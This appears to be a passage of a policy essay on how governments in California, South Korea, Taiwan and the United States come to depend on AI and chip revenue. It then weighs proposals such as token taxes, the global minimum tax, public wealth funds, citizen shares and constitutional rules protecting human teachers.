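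California depends on AI money mainly through taxes on its residents' income. Technology companies pay employees partly in shares, which the state taxes as income. CalMatters (2026) reported an estimate by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, that tax withheld on such pay at some of the largest companies made up about 10% of all income tax withholding in 2025. An earlier entry in the office's *California Economy and Taxes* series put the share at 6% in 2023.

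This figure is a rough measure of dependence on AI. Companies such as Apple sell much besides AI, so it includes pay that has little to do with AI. It also leaves out the tax that other Californians pay when they sell shares at a profit.

The California budget that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in June 2026 relied on AI revenue to delay major cuts to health care, especially for undocumented immigrants, according to CalMatters' *Becerra faces a $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (2026). Those cuts will take effect in 2027 unless Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, finds the money elsewhere.

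California's Legislative Analyst expects a deficit of $2 billion in Becerra's first budget and more than $15 billion a year after that, even if the stock market only slows. If it crashes in 2027, the yearly gap would exceed $30 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State analyst warns of devastating budget deficits in California* (2026). The state would have to undo almost every expansion since 2019, apart from increases in school funding, to close even the $15 billion gap by cutting services. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) thinks total revenue losses could reach $100 billion in a repeat of the dot-com crash.

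California has nevertheless kept taxing the people and firms it depends on. In November 2026 voters made permanent an income tax of 10% to 12% on top earners, many of whom work in technology. They also doubled the limit on the state's reserve to 20% of general tax revenue. The June budget extended a cap on business tax credits and applied sales tax to some software, according to EIN Presswire's *2026-27 Enacted Budget*, a summary by critics of the majority party.

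California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 that several large AI companies opposed, then signed a narrower one in 2025. He said the first bill targeted models by size instead of risk. Nothing on record shows that tax revenue influenced him.

### Chip taxes in South Korea and Taiwan

The South Korean companies Samsung Electronics and SK hynix make most of the memory chips that AI data centres need. The country's finance ministry expects corporation tax from all companies to reach 136.4 trillion won in 2026, out of total tax revenue of 478.6 trillion (The Korea Times, *Tax revenue estimated to hit record high in 2026 on chip boom*, 2026). That is 28.5%, up from about 23% a year earlier. The ministry forecasts that corporation tax will raise 216.7 trillion won in 2027, more than income tax for the first time since 2012.

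Chip profits can also collapse. South Korea's corporation tax revenue fell by 40% between 2022 and 2024, from 103.6 to 62.5 trillion won, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027* (2026). The government therefore proposed a Future Fund to hold revenue above the long-term trend. Opposition legislators called it a slush fund and wanted to use the money to repay debt instead, while local governments objected because existing law gives them a share of excess tax revenue.

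The parties reached a deal on 2 December 2026. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Budget reaches 825 trillion won after bipartisan deal*, 104.4 trillion of the fund's 162.3 trillion won will stay in reserve, and local governments will get 15.8 trillion won in support instead of 5 trillion. The budget also adds money for child care, school buildings and small businesses. The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026) reports that ministers may now change up to 20% of the fund's spending without parliament's approval, rather than the 30% they had wanted.

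The government has asked the industry for more despite relying on its taxes. The labour minister and the president both called for a debate on how to share excess corporate gains, partly to narrow the pay gap between large and small firms (Jung, 2026, *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?*). The pressure continued even after the chipmakers' parent groups promised 4,755 trillion won of investment, much of it in regions the government wanted to develop (Nam, 2026, *Chipmakers face pressure to share ‘excess profits’ despite investment pledge*).

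Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and AI servers. TSMC, its largest chipmaker, recorded an income tax charge for 2024 equal to roughly 6% of the island's tax revenue. Much of the recent tax windfall has come from other sources, including taxes on share trading. *Tax revenue surges amid boom in stock market* (Hsu, 2026) reports that these taxes drove a 28.9% rise in tax revenue in August 2026. In the first ten months of the year, the central government collected 38% more tax than it had planned.

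Taiwan's politicians have competed to hand out the money. In August President Lai Ching-te proposed paying everyone NT$10,000 (about $314) so that the "AI dividend can be shared by all". The opposition demanded double, Tom's Hardware reported in *AI server boom funds $314 universal cash payout in Taiwan*. In November the opposition used its majority to pass a law for NT$20,000 each, by 50 votes to 46, according to 손's report for the South Korean broadcaster SBS, *'AI보너스' 전 국민께*. The cabinet questions whether the law is constitutional, so people may never receive the larger sum.

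The larger payment, NT$20,000 per person, would cost about NT$471 billion. President Lai's whole programme of family support for 2027 would cost NT$373 billion, according to The Tribune's *Universal NT$10,000 (USD 314.44) cash handout to be included in 2027 budget*. Like Alaska's dividend, the payments could compete with public services for money. Taiwan's central bank governor has warned against making them permanent, as UA.News reported in *Kuomintang seeks passage of NT$20,000 payout law*.

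### Washington's share of chip sales to China

The American government has begun to earn money from a trade it used to restrict for security reasons. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD reportedly agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from AI chip sales to China. President Trump raised the figure to 25% in December, when he approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. The constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration used an import tariff. Chips made in Taiwan incur the 25% when they pass through the United States for mandatory testing on their way to China, as HotHardware explained in *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips*.

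Huamani and Rugaber (2026) reported in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* that by May 2026 officials had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties, including some that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. In July, a commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

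Even if all the approved chips were delivered, the tariff would raise only $3.4 billion, less than a tenth of one percent of federal revenue. HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved* cites an estimate that 1.5 million H200s would sell for about $23 billion, or around $15,000 each, which would make the approved chips worth $13.5 billion. Revenue on that scale is unlikely to have driven the decision to approve the exports. Nvidia had lobbied against the restrictions, and the administration also wanted better relations with Beijing.

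In November 2026 the administration stopped Chinese firms from renting the newest chips remotely, while the treasury secretary said that sales of older chips needed no further limits. The government collects the tariff on those sales but did not collect it on the rentals, so revenue could explain the choice. A concern for security would also explain it, because the rented chips were more powerful.

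The US government has also become a shareholder. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants the company was due. The government gains when Intel's shares rise, but by agreeing to vote with the board on most matters, it gave up much of the control that an owner of that size would normally have.

### When dependence changed a decision

The table lists each government's dependence alongside a decision in which the industry and the public wanted different things, or in which politicians had to divide the windfall. The measures of dependence differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

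| Government | Measure of dependence | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 US states, 2003 | One payment worth 0.5% of state taxes | Philip Morris's appeal bond | Supported a lower bond |
| Ireland, 2016–2024 | Three firms paying 13% of tax in 2024 | Apple's back taxes | Sided with Apple and lost |
| Loudoun County, 2025 | 38% of general fund | New data centres | Tightened approval |
| California, 2026 | 10% of income tax withholding | Taxes on top earners and business | Kept or raised them |
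| South Korea, 2026 | 28.5% of tax from all companies | Use of chip revenue | Saved most, spent more on services |
| United States, 2025–2026 | Under 0.1% of federal revenue | Chip sales to China | Allowed more sales |

The calculation from Bates and Lien's theory, which multiplies an industry's share of revenue by the fraction it could withdraw, fits these cases better than the share alone. By share alone, Loudoun would have been the most accommodating government and the United States the least. Philip Morris might have withheld its entire payment, which was 0.5% of the states' taxes. Loudoun's existing data centres could hardly leave, and if the new rules cost the county 1% of what the industry pays, it would lose 0.38% of its revenue. The revenue at risk was therefore about the same as a percentage, although Loudoun's share was 76 times as large.

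US states helped Philip Morris cut its appeal bond by 43%, and Ireland spent eight years resisting a tax payment from Apple that it eventually had to take. In both cases the government sided with the company on something that affected it directly, such as its legal liability or its tax bill. None of these industries seems to have pushed a government to stop paying for something unrelated, such as schools. But a rule requiring human teachers would directly affect AI firms that sold tutoring.

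Voters did best when they could see the harm or decide the matter themselves. Loudoun's residents lived next to the buildings, and Californians voted directly on the income tax. Companies did better when officials acted quickly or settled technical questions that few people followed, like the size of a court bond or the terms of an export licence. Rules on how many human teachers to train or which software schools may buy would be similarly technical and little followed.

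Most of these industries still employ people, which makes them an imperfect guide to AI-run firms. Foreign companies that Ireland's investment agency supports employ around 300,000 people there, about a tenth of the workforce, so Irish ministers had jobs to protect as well as taxes. South Korea's income tax revenue has risen partly because chip workers received larger bonuses. California's 10% comes from tax on employees' pay, so that revenue would disappear if AI companies replaced their engineers with AI systems.

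These few striking cases, like the oil states, cannot show how often dependence changes policy. Local votes on data centres would allow a fairer test, because many American counties now have data centres, their reliance on the revenue varies widely, and researchers could collect every approval and refusal, including those that never made the news.

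## Proposals for keeping public budgets tied to citizens

Philip Morris won help from 37 states because it could stop paying them, whereas Loudoun County's data centres could not easily leave. Economists, legislators and AI companies have proposed ways to make it harder for firms to withhold public money, or to give citizens a claim on it. The main questions about each proposal are who could still withhold the money, what would stop a later government from undoing the arrangement, and what the experience of oil states, towns and industry-dependent governments suggests about it.

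### Taxes that follow the customer

Korinek and Lockwood match taxes and other measures to the stages of their model.

| Period | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Before AI displaces most labour | Public wealth funds, promises by AI firms to share exceptional profits, broad ownership of AI companies, research into tools that help workers |
| People produce little but still do the consuming | Consumption taxes, including taxes on AI and robot services sold to final users |
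| AI systems absorb a large share of output | Taxes on AI capital, computing hardware and robots |

One proposal for the middle period is to tax only what final users buy. If a bakery had to pay tax on the AI that plans its deliveries, it would use less of a tool that makes bread cheaper, and the government can raise the same revenue by taxing the bread. A value-added tax already works this way because businesses get back the tax on their purchases.

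They would also raise more from things in fixed supply, such as land, radio spectrum and satellite orbits. Landowners cannot move their land abroad, so they have little leverage against a tax on its value. Such taxes could not fund a whole government today, though. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources account for less than 5% of income.

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the words or parts of words that language models read and write. Companies usually bill by the token. The AI company would add a percentage to its bill and pass the money to the government of the customer's country. At 10%, the company would owe 10 cents in tax on $1 worth of tokens. Sales to other businesses would be exempt, as would AI companies below a revenue threshold.

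The AI company has an incentive to report fewer tokens than it sold, or to hide the ones a model produces while reasoning. Irwin and colleagues would therefore require the cloud company that runs the model to keep its own count. If auditors could not verify that count from outside, the tax office would charge a standard amount for that type of model, much as Norway taxes oil at standard prices. As a last resort, the AI company would have to open the model's workings to auditors. Researchers have not yet solved the technical problems in the first two methods, so for now a government would need the third, more intrusive one. A firm that runs an openly available model on its own machines would escape all three, unless governments kept a register of advanced chips.

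An AI company could not avoid the tax by moving its profits or servers, because the tax depends on where the customer is. A foreign government could still interfere, as the United States did when it threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a bloc the size of the EU would resist such pressure better than one country.

One proposal is to tax tokens rather than computing operations, partly because the tax would stay constant if engineers halved the computing needed for an answer. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but the proposed tax is a percentage of the price, so revenue would also halve if competition passed the saving on to customers.

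### Why pass it early?

Irwin and colleagues want legislators to act before governments "lose all incentives" to look after their citizens. They say most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because the state does not need their labour. This is wrong about Oman, where oil revenue paid for schools and health care, and about Saudi Arabia, where the state gives most citizens a fairly comfortable living.

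A better reason to act soon is that AI firms still supply a small part of most budgets, so they have less leverage over governments. Legislators could pass the tax now and collect it later, since Irwin and colleagues suggest phasing it in only once AI profits reach transformative levels. The delay would also ease some of the worry about discouraging new companies.

Passing the tax early would secure the revenue but would not determine how the government spends it. A government that had lost interest in its citizens would keep the tax for the revenue and stop employing teachers.

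The tax would also do little to protect teachers by making AI more expensive. If a human lesson costs a dollar and an AI lesson costs 10 cents, a 10% tax raises the AI price to 11 cents, and closing the gap would take a 900% tax. Few parents would notice the tax because it would be included in the subscription price, so it would be a poor substitute for the property-tax bills that seem to have kept Colombian voters alert.

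### A floor under company tax

A consumption tax avoids the problem of mobile profits, but governments will also want to tax profits. By August 2026 more than 60 countries had adopted a global minimum tax, according to GGI Global Alliance's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026). The tax applies to multinational groups with at least €750 million in annual revenue and aims for an effective rate of 15% in every country where they earn profits.

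Suppose a multinational group earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%, and the minimum rate is 15%. That country can collect the missing $10 million itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country may collect it, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can.

The 15% global minimum tax reduces what a firm gains by moving profit abroad. Moving a dollar of profit from a country with a 25% rate to one with no tax saves 25 cents without the minimum and 10 cents with it. The minimum is also harder to undo than most taxes, because if a country drops its own top-up tax, other countries can collect the money instead. Ireland gave up its 12.5% rate for large companies for this reason.

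But the rules let a firm exclude some profit from the top-up in proportion to its payroll and physical assets in a country. An AI-run firm has little payroll but many physical assets. At the rules' long-run rate of 5% of asset value, a $20 billion data centre would exempt $1 billion of profit a year, saving the firm up to $150 million in top-up tax.

A larger gap is the exemption for American companies. In 2025 Congress drafted a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American firms, then dropped it once the other large rich economies agreed to an exemption. Countries adopted that exemption in a January 2026 package. Groups with American parents no longer face the parent-country and backstop rules, although a country's own top-up tax still applies to them. An American AI company that books profits in a country without a top-up tax is therefore taxed mainly under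 American law. More changes followed on 11 September, according to Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework* (2026). Governments will start to review one another's legislation, whereas until now each country has judged its own.

A companion reform would help countries that buy AI but do not make it. It would allow countries where the largest multinationals make sales to tax a quarter of those companies' profits above a 10% margin. A company with $100 billion in revenue and $40 billion in profit has $30 billion above that margin, so $7.5 billion would be divided among those countries. If a tenth of its sales were in France, France could tax $750 million of profit and, at its 25% rate, collect about $190 million. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* attributes the reform's delay mainly to American objections. The Trust, which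 works on sharing AI's economic gains, would raise the quarter to as much as a half and the minimum rate perhaps to 25%, but it concedes that this is unlikely soon. Countries have at least asked the OECD for a plan to continue work on taxing the digital economy, as Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reported.

A higher tax floor would make revenue from AI firms more dependable, but it would not make the budget depend more on citizens. It would help protect human-run sectors indirectly, because firms that gain little by leaving have less leverage against rules they dislike.

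### Owning the machines

Growiec and colleagues think taxes on AI use will fade in importance, because the income from very capable AI will go mainly to the owners of the machines it runs on. In their model, output needs physical capital K, which includes computing hardware and robots, and thinking S, which people and AI software supply. More of one is a poor substitute for the other. In a simple version of this model, in which the two have equal weight, physical capital's share of income is

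Capital share = S / (K + S)

With equal amounts of thinking and machines, machines' share of income is one half. If software makes thinking ten times as plentiful while the stock of machines stays the same, that share rises to 91%. Machines remain scarcer than software because developers can copy software onto new machines almost at once. A token tax might at first reduce inequality more than a tax on capital, because few people own AI software, but the token tax's effect would shrink along with software's share of income.

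Few people own much capital either. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for ownership of listed shares.

Universal basic capital would give each person a stake in that income. Taxing capital and paying everyone an equal cash sum could produce the same distribution, and Growiec and colleagues find that a tax of nearly 100% would match perfectly equal ownership. They suspect the tax would work less well in practice. The few remaining owners would have reason to hide capital, move it abroad, or lobby for payments that grew more slowly than profits, whereas a stake grows automatically with the capital.

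They add that people must not be able to sell their stakes or buy other people's. Such sales caused problems in Russia, where the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply because they needed cash, which helped a small group take control of much of the country's industry.

### A state fund or shares for each person

A state could instead hold the shares in a public fund. Companies would pay dividends into one account, and the government would decide how much reached citizens. This would put the government in much the same position as those of the oil states after nationalisation. Alaska's constitution protects its public fund, but the governor still halved the dividend paid to citizens.

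If people held the shares themselves, companies would owe them the dividends. A government that wanted the money would have to tax or confiscate it, account by account, and owners could sue. Citizens would also earn income from the market again. By Olson and McGuire's reasoning, that would give voters a reason to limit taxes that shrink the economy.

The fund would have more power over the companies, because one body with half the votes could direct a firm, while millions of people with a few shares each hardly could. It could even vote to keep AI out of schools. I think individual shares are safer if the concern is that the government might neglect its people, and a fund is better if the concern is that the companies might. Either kind of ownership would give voters a small stake in the profits of firms that sell AI tutors.

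### Offers and bills in 2026

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that AI companies with at least $200 million in annual revenue pay a one-time tax equal to half their stock, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*. Sanders expects the resulting fund to hold about $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year, which is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. The plan also sets aside money for housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the fund and could use its votes to block company decisions.

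A president with the Senate's support could thus fill the commission with allies over time. A levy on half of a company's stock could also discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood show that a surprise tax on existing capital would in theory raise money without discouraging later investment, but they call it impractical because owners would fear another. It would be hard to convince owners that this levy was the last.

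OpenAI has offered much less. After more than a year of talks with White House officials, it proposed donating 1% to 5% of its shares to start a public wealth fund, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also wants five other large companies to give 5% each. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value the six stakes at about $800 billion. If the government sold a tenth of the original shares each year while they gained 10% annually, it would collect about $1.4 trillion over ten years and then have nothing left. That averages $140 billion a year, about 3% of the $4.7 trillion in revenue that ITIF's calculation started from. Hill and Menke would prefer a permanent fund like Norway's. An $800 billion permanent fund paying 5% would give each American roughly $120 a year.

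President Trump told *TIME* that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, modeled on the government's Intel shares, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A government that regulates a company and profits from its shares has a conflict of interest. Abdullahi (2026) notes this concern about the OpenAI talks in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*.

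Anthropic announced in October that it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund if its shareholders approve. The board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline it has yet to announce, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). The company would own the fund, which could give to charities or to "specific populations". At the company's valuation of close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, 5% would be worth nearly $50 billion. AI companies have not decided who will choose the beneficiaries of such plans, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*.

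Elon Musk replied that Anthropic should give shares directly to the public. He promised every American child one share of SpaceX, which now also develops AI models. The shares, at about $146 each, would cost $10.7 billion.

These companies would all give voluntarily, and none would give citizens a right to more. OpenAI could not take back shares it had donated, but the public would depend on the government to pass on the money. With Anthropic's fund, the public would depend on the company, which would keep control of it. Senator Mark Kelly's proposed AI Horizon Fund, described in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, would collect contributions from technology firms for workers, infrastructure and environmental repair, so the money would reach at least some people through their work.

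### Paying citizens, then taxing them

In *Addressing the Natural Resource Curse* (2003), the economists Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian suggested that oil states instead pay their oil revenue directly to citizens. They calculated that Nigeria had earned about $350 billion from oil over 35 years, while the share of its people living on less than a dollar a day rose from about 36% to nearly 70%. They blamed waste and corruption. Todd Moss, Caroline Lambert and Stephanie Majerowicz developed the idea in *Oil to Cash* (2015). The government would pay everyone the same amount openly and regularly, then tax part of it back as income, so that people would care how officials spent the taxes.

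An AI-funded state could do the same with taxes on AI firms. Suppose it paid each adult $10,000 and took back 30%. The treasury would have $3,000 per adult to spend, the same as if it had paid out $7,000 and kept the rest. The only difference is that people would receive the full $10,000 and then see the government take $3,000 of it.

This might recreate part of the fiscal bargain, although the Colombians who seemed to watch their taxes closely were paying out of their own earnings.

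However, citizens would not regain the power to withhold revenue. If an adult refused to pay the $3,000, the government could stop paying the $10,000 and come out $7,000 ahead. In Bates and Lien's terms, these taxpayers could withdraw none of the revenue, however large a share of the total their taxes make up on paper. The scheme would make taxpayers watchful but give them no bargaining power, so they would have to rely on their votes. Dividends from shares that people owned themselves would be different, because the state could not cancel that income simply by not sending it.

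The state can also let inflation erode a payment. In December 2010, Iran began paying nearly all its residents 455,000 rials a month, worth about $45 at the time, to make up for higher fuel and bread prices. It left the sum unchanged for over a decade while prices rose several-fold. Growiec and colleagues would avoid this by tying payments to income from capital, but the government would control that index too.

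Cash payments can also compete for funding with the services they were supposed to improve, as Alaska's dividend did. Parents who received $10,000 each might demand a larger payment instead of better schools.

### Rules that bind later governments

Most of these schemes need a promise that survives a change of government, and an ordinary tax law does little to secure one. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by Carnegie Mellon researchers, lists as an advantage that Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, but a later Congress could repeal them in the same way.

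Earmarking a tax, which means reserving its revenue for one purpose, is only slightly stronger. If a token tax raised $10 billion for teachers' pay, the legislature could cut $10 billion from the schools' ordinary funding. Schools would then have no more money than before, even though an audit would show that all the earmarked money went to teachers' pay.

Chad's rule for its oil money had outside enforcement and still failed. In 1999, to get World Bank support for a pipeline, the country passed a law that reserved most of its oil royalties for priorities such as health and schooling, and 10% for future generations. Oil began to flow in 2003. By early 2006 the government, which was fighting rebels, had abolished the fund for future generations and added security to the list of priorities. The World Bank suspended its loans, then accepted weaker terms, and ended the arrangement in 2008 when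 Chad repaid early. The bank could enforce the rule only while Chad needed its money, and Chad no longer did once it had oil revenue.

California has mostly kept a similar promise. In 1988 its voters wrote minimum funding for schools and community colleges into the constitution, usually about 40% of the state's general revenue. The legislature can suspend the guarantee for a year with a two-thirds vote, which it has done only a few times, but must then restore the funding as revenue recovers. Only voters can remove the guarantee. It has lasted through four recessions partly because teachers' unions and millions of parents would notice a breach. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's view that a promise holds as long as its recipients can punish whoever breaks it. Norway's fund rule is weaker in law, but its main parties keep to it.

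Independent funds depend on the same kind of support, as Kuwait showed when it opened its fund for future generations to wartime borrowing.

### Income for people or work for teachers

California's guarantee protects school funding but does not require schools to spend it on people. If state law allowed AI tutors, a school district could buy them, dismiss its teachers and still receive its full share. Wealth funds, universal basic capital and cash payments have even less to do with how schools are staffed. Any of them could leave a dismissed teacher fairly well off while the town school has no human teachers. Consumption taxes and the global minimum tax would bring in revenue that a government could spend on payments to citizens or on human teachers.

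In a footnote, Korinek and Lockwood cite work by Korinek and Megan Juelfs (2024) on whether governments should make payments conditional on work once labour has lost most of its value. They found that people are generally better off if they can choose whether to work, except when work has benefits that workers overlook, such as a structure to the day, or benefits for others, such as social ties and political stability. By that standard, a teacher's lost income is a weak argument for protecting teaching jobs, because cash can replace it. Better arguments are that children gain something from being taught by a person, or that the country is more stable when people have work.

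A measure to protect human work would have to specify that work. For example, a constitution could set a maximum number of pupils for each human teacher, and any parent could check the rule by looking into a classroom. Unlike a guaranteed share of revenue, this rule would stay in force when the budget shrank or AI lessons became cheaper. It would be expensive if teachers' pay had to keep up with incomes elsewhere, as the worked example showed. A bored teacher could also satisfy the rule while leaving the teaching to software. Voters who wanted more than a human presence would also have to defend teachers' training and pay, which no constitution can fix for forty years.
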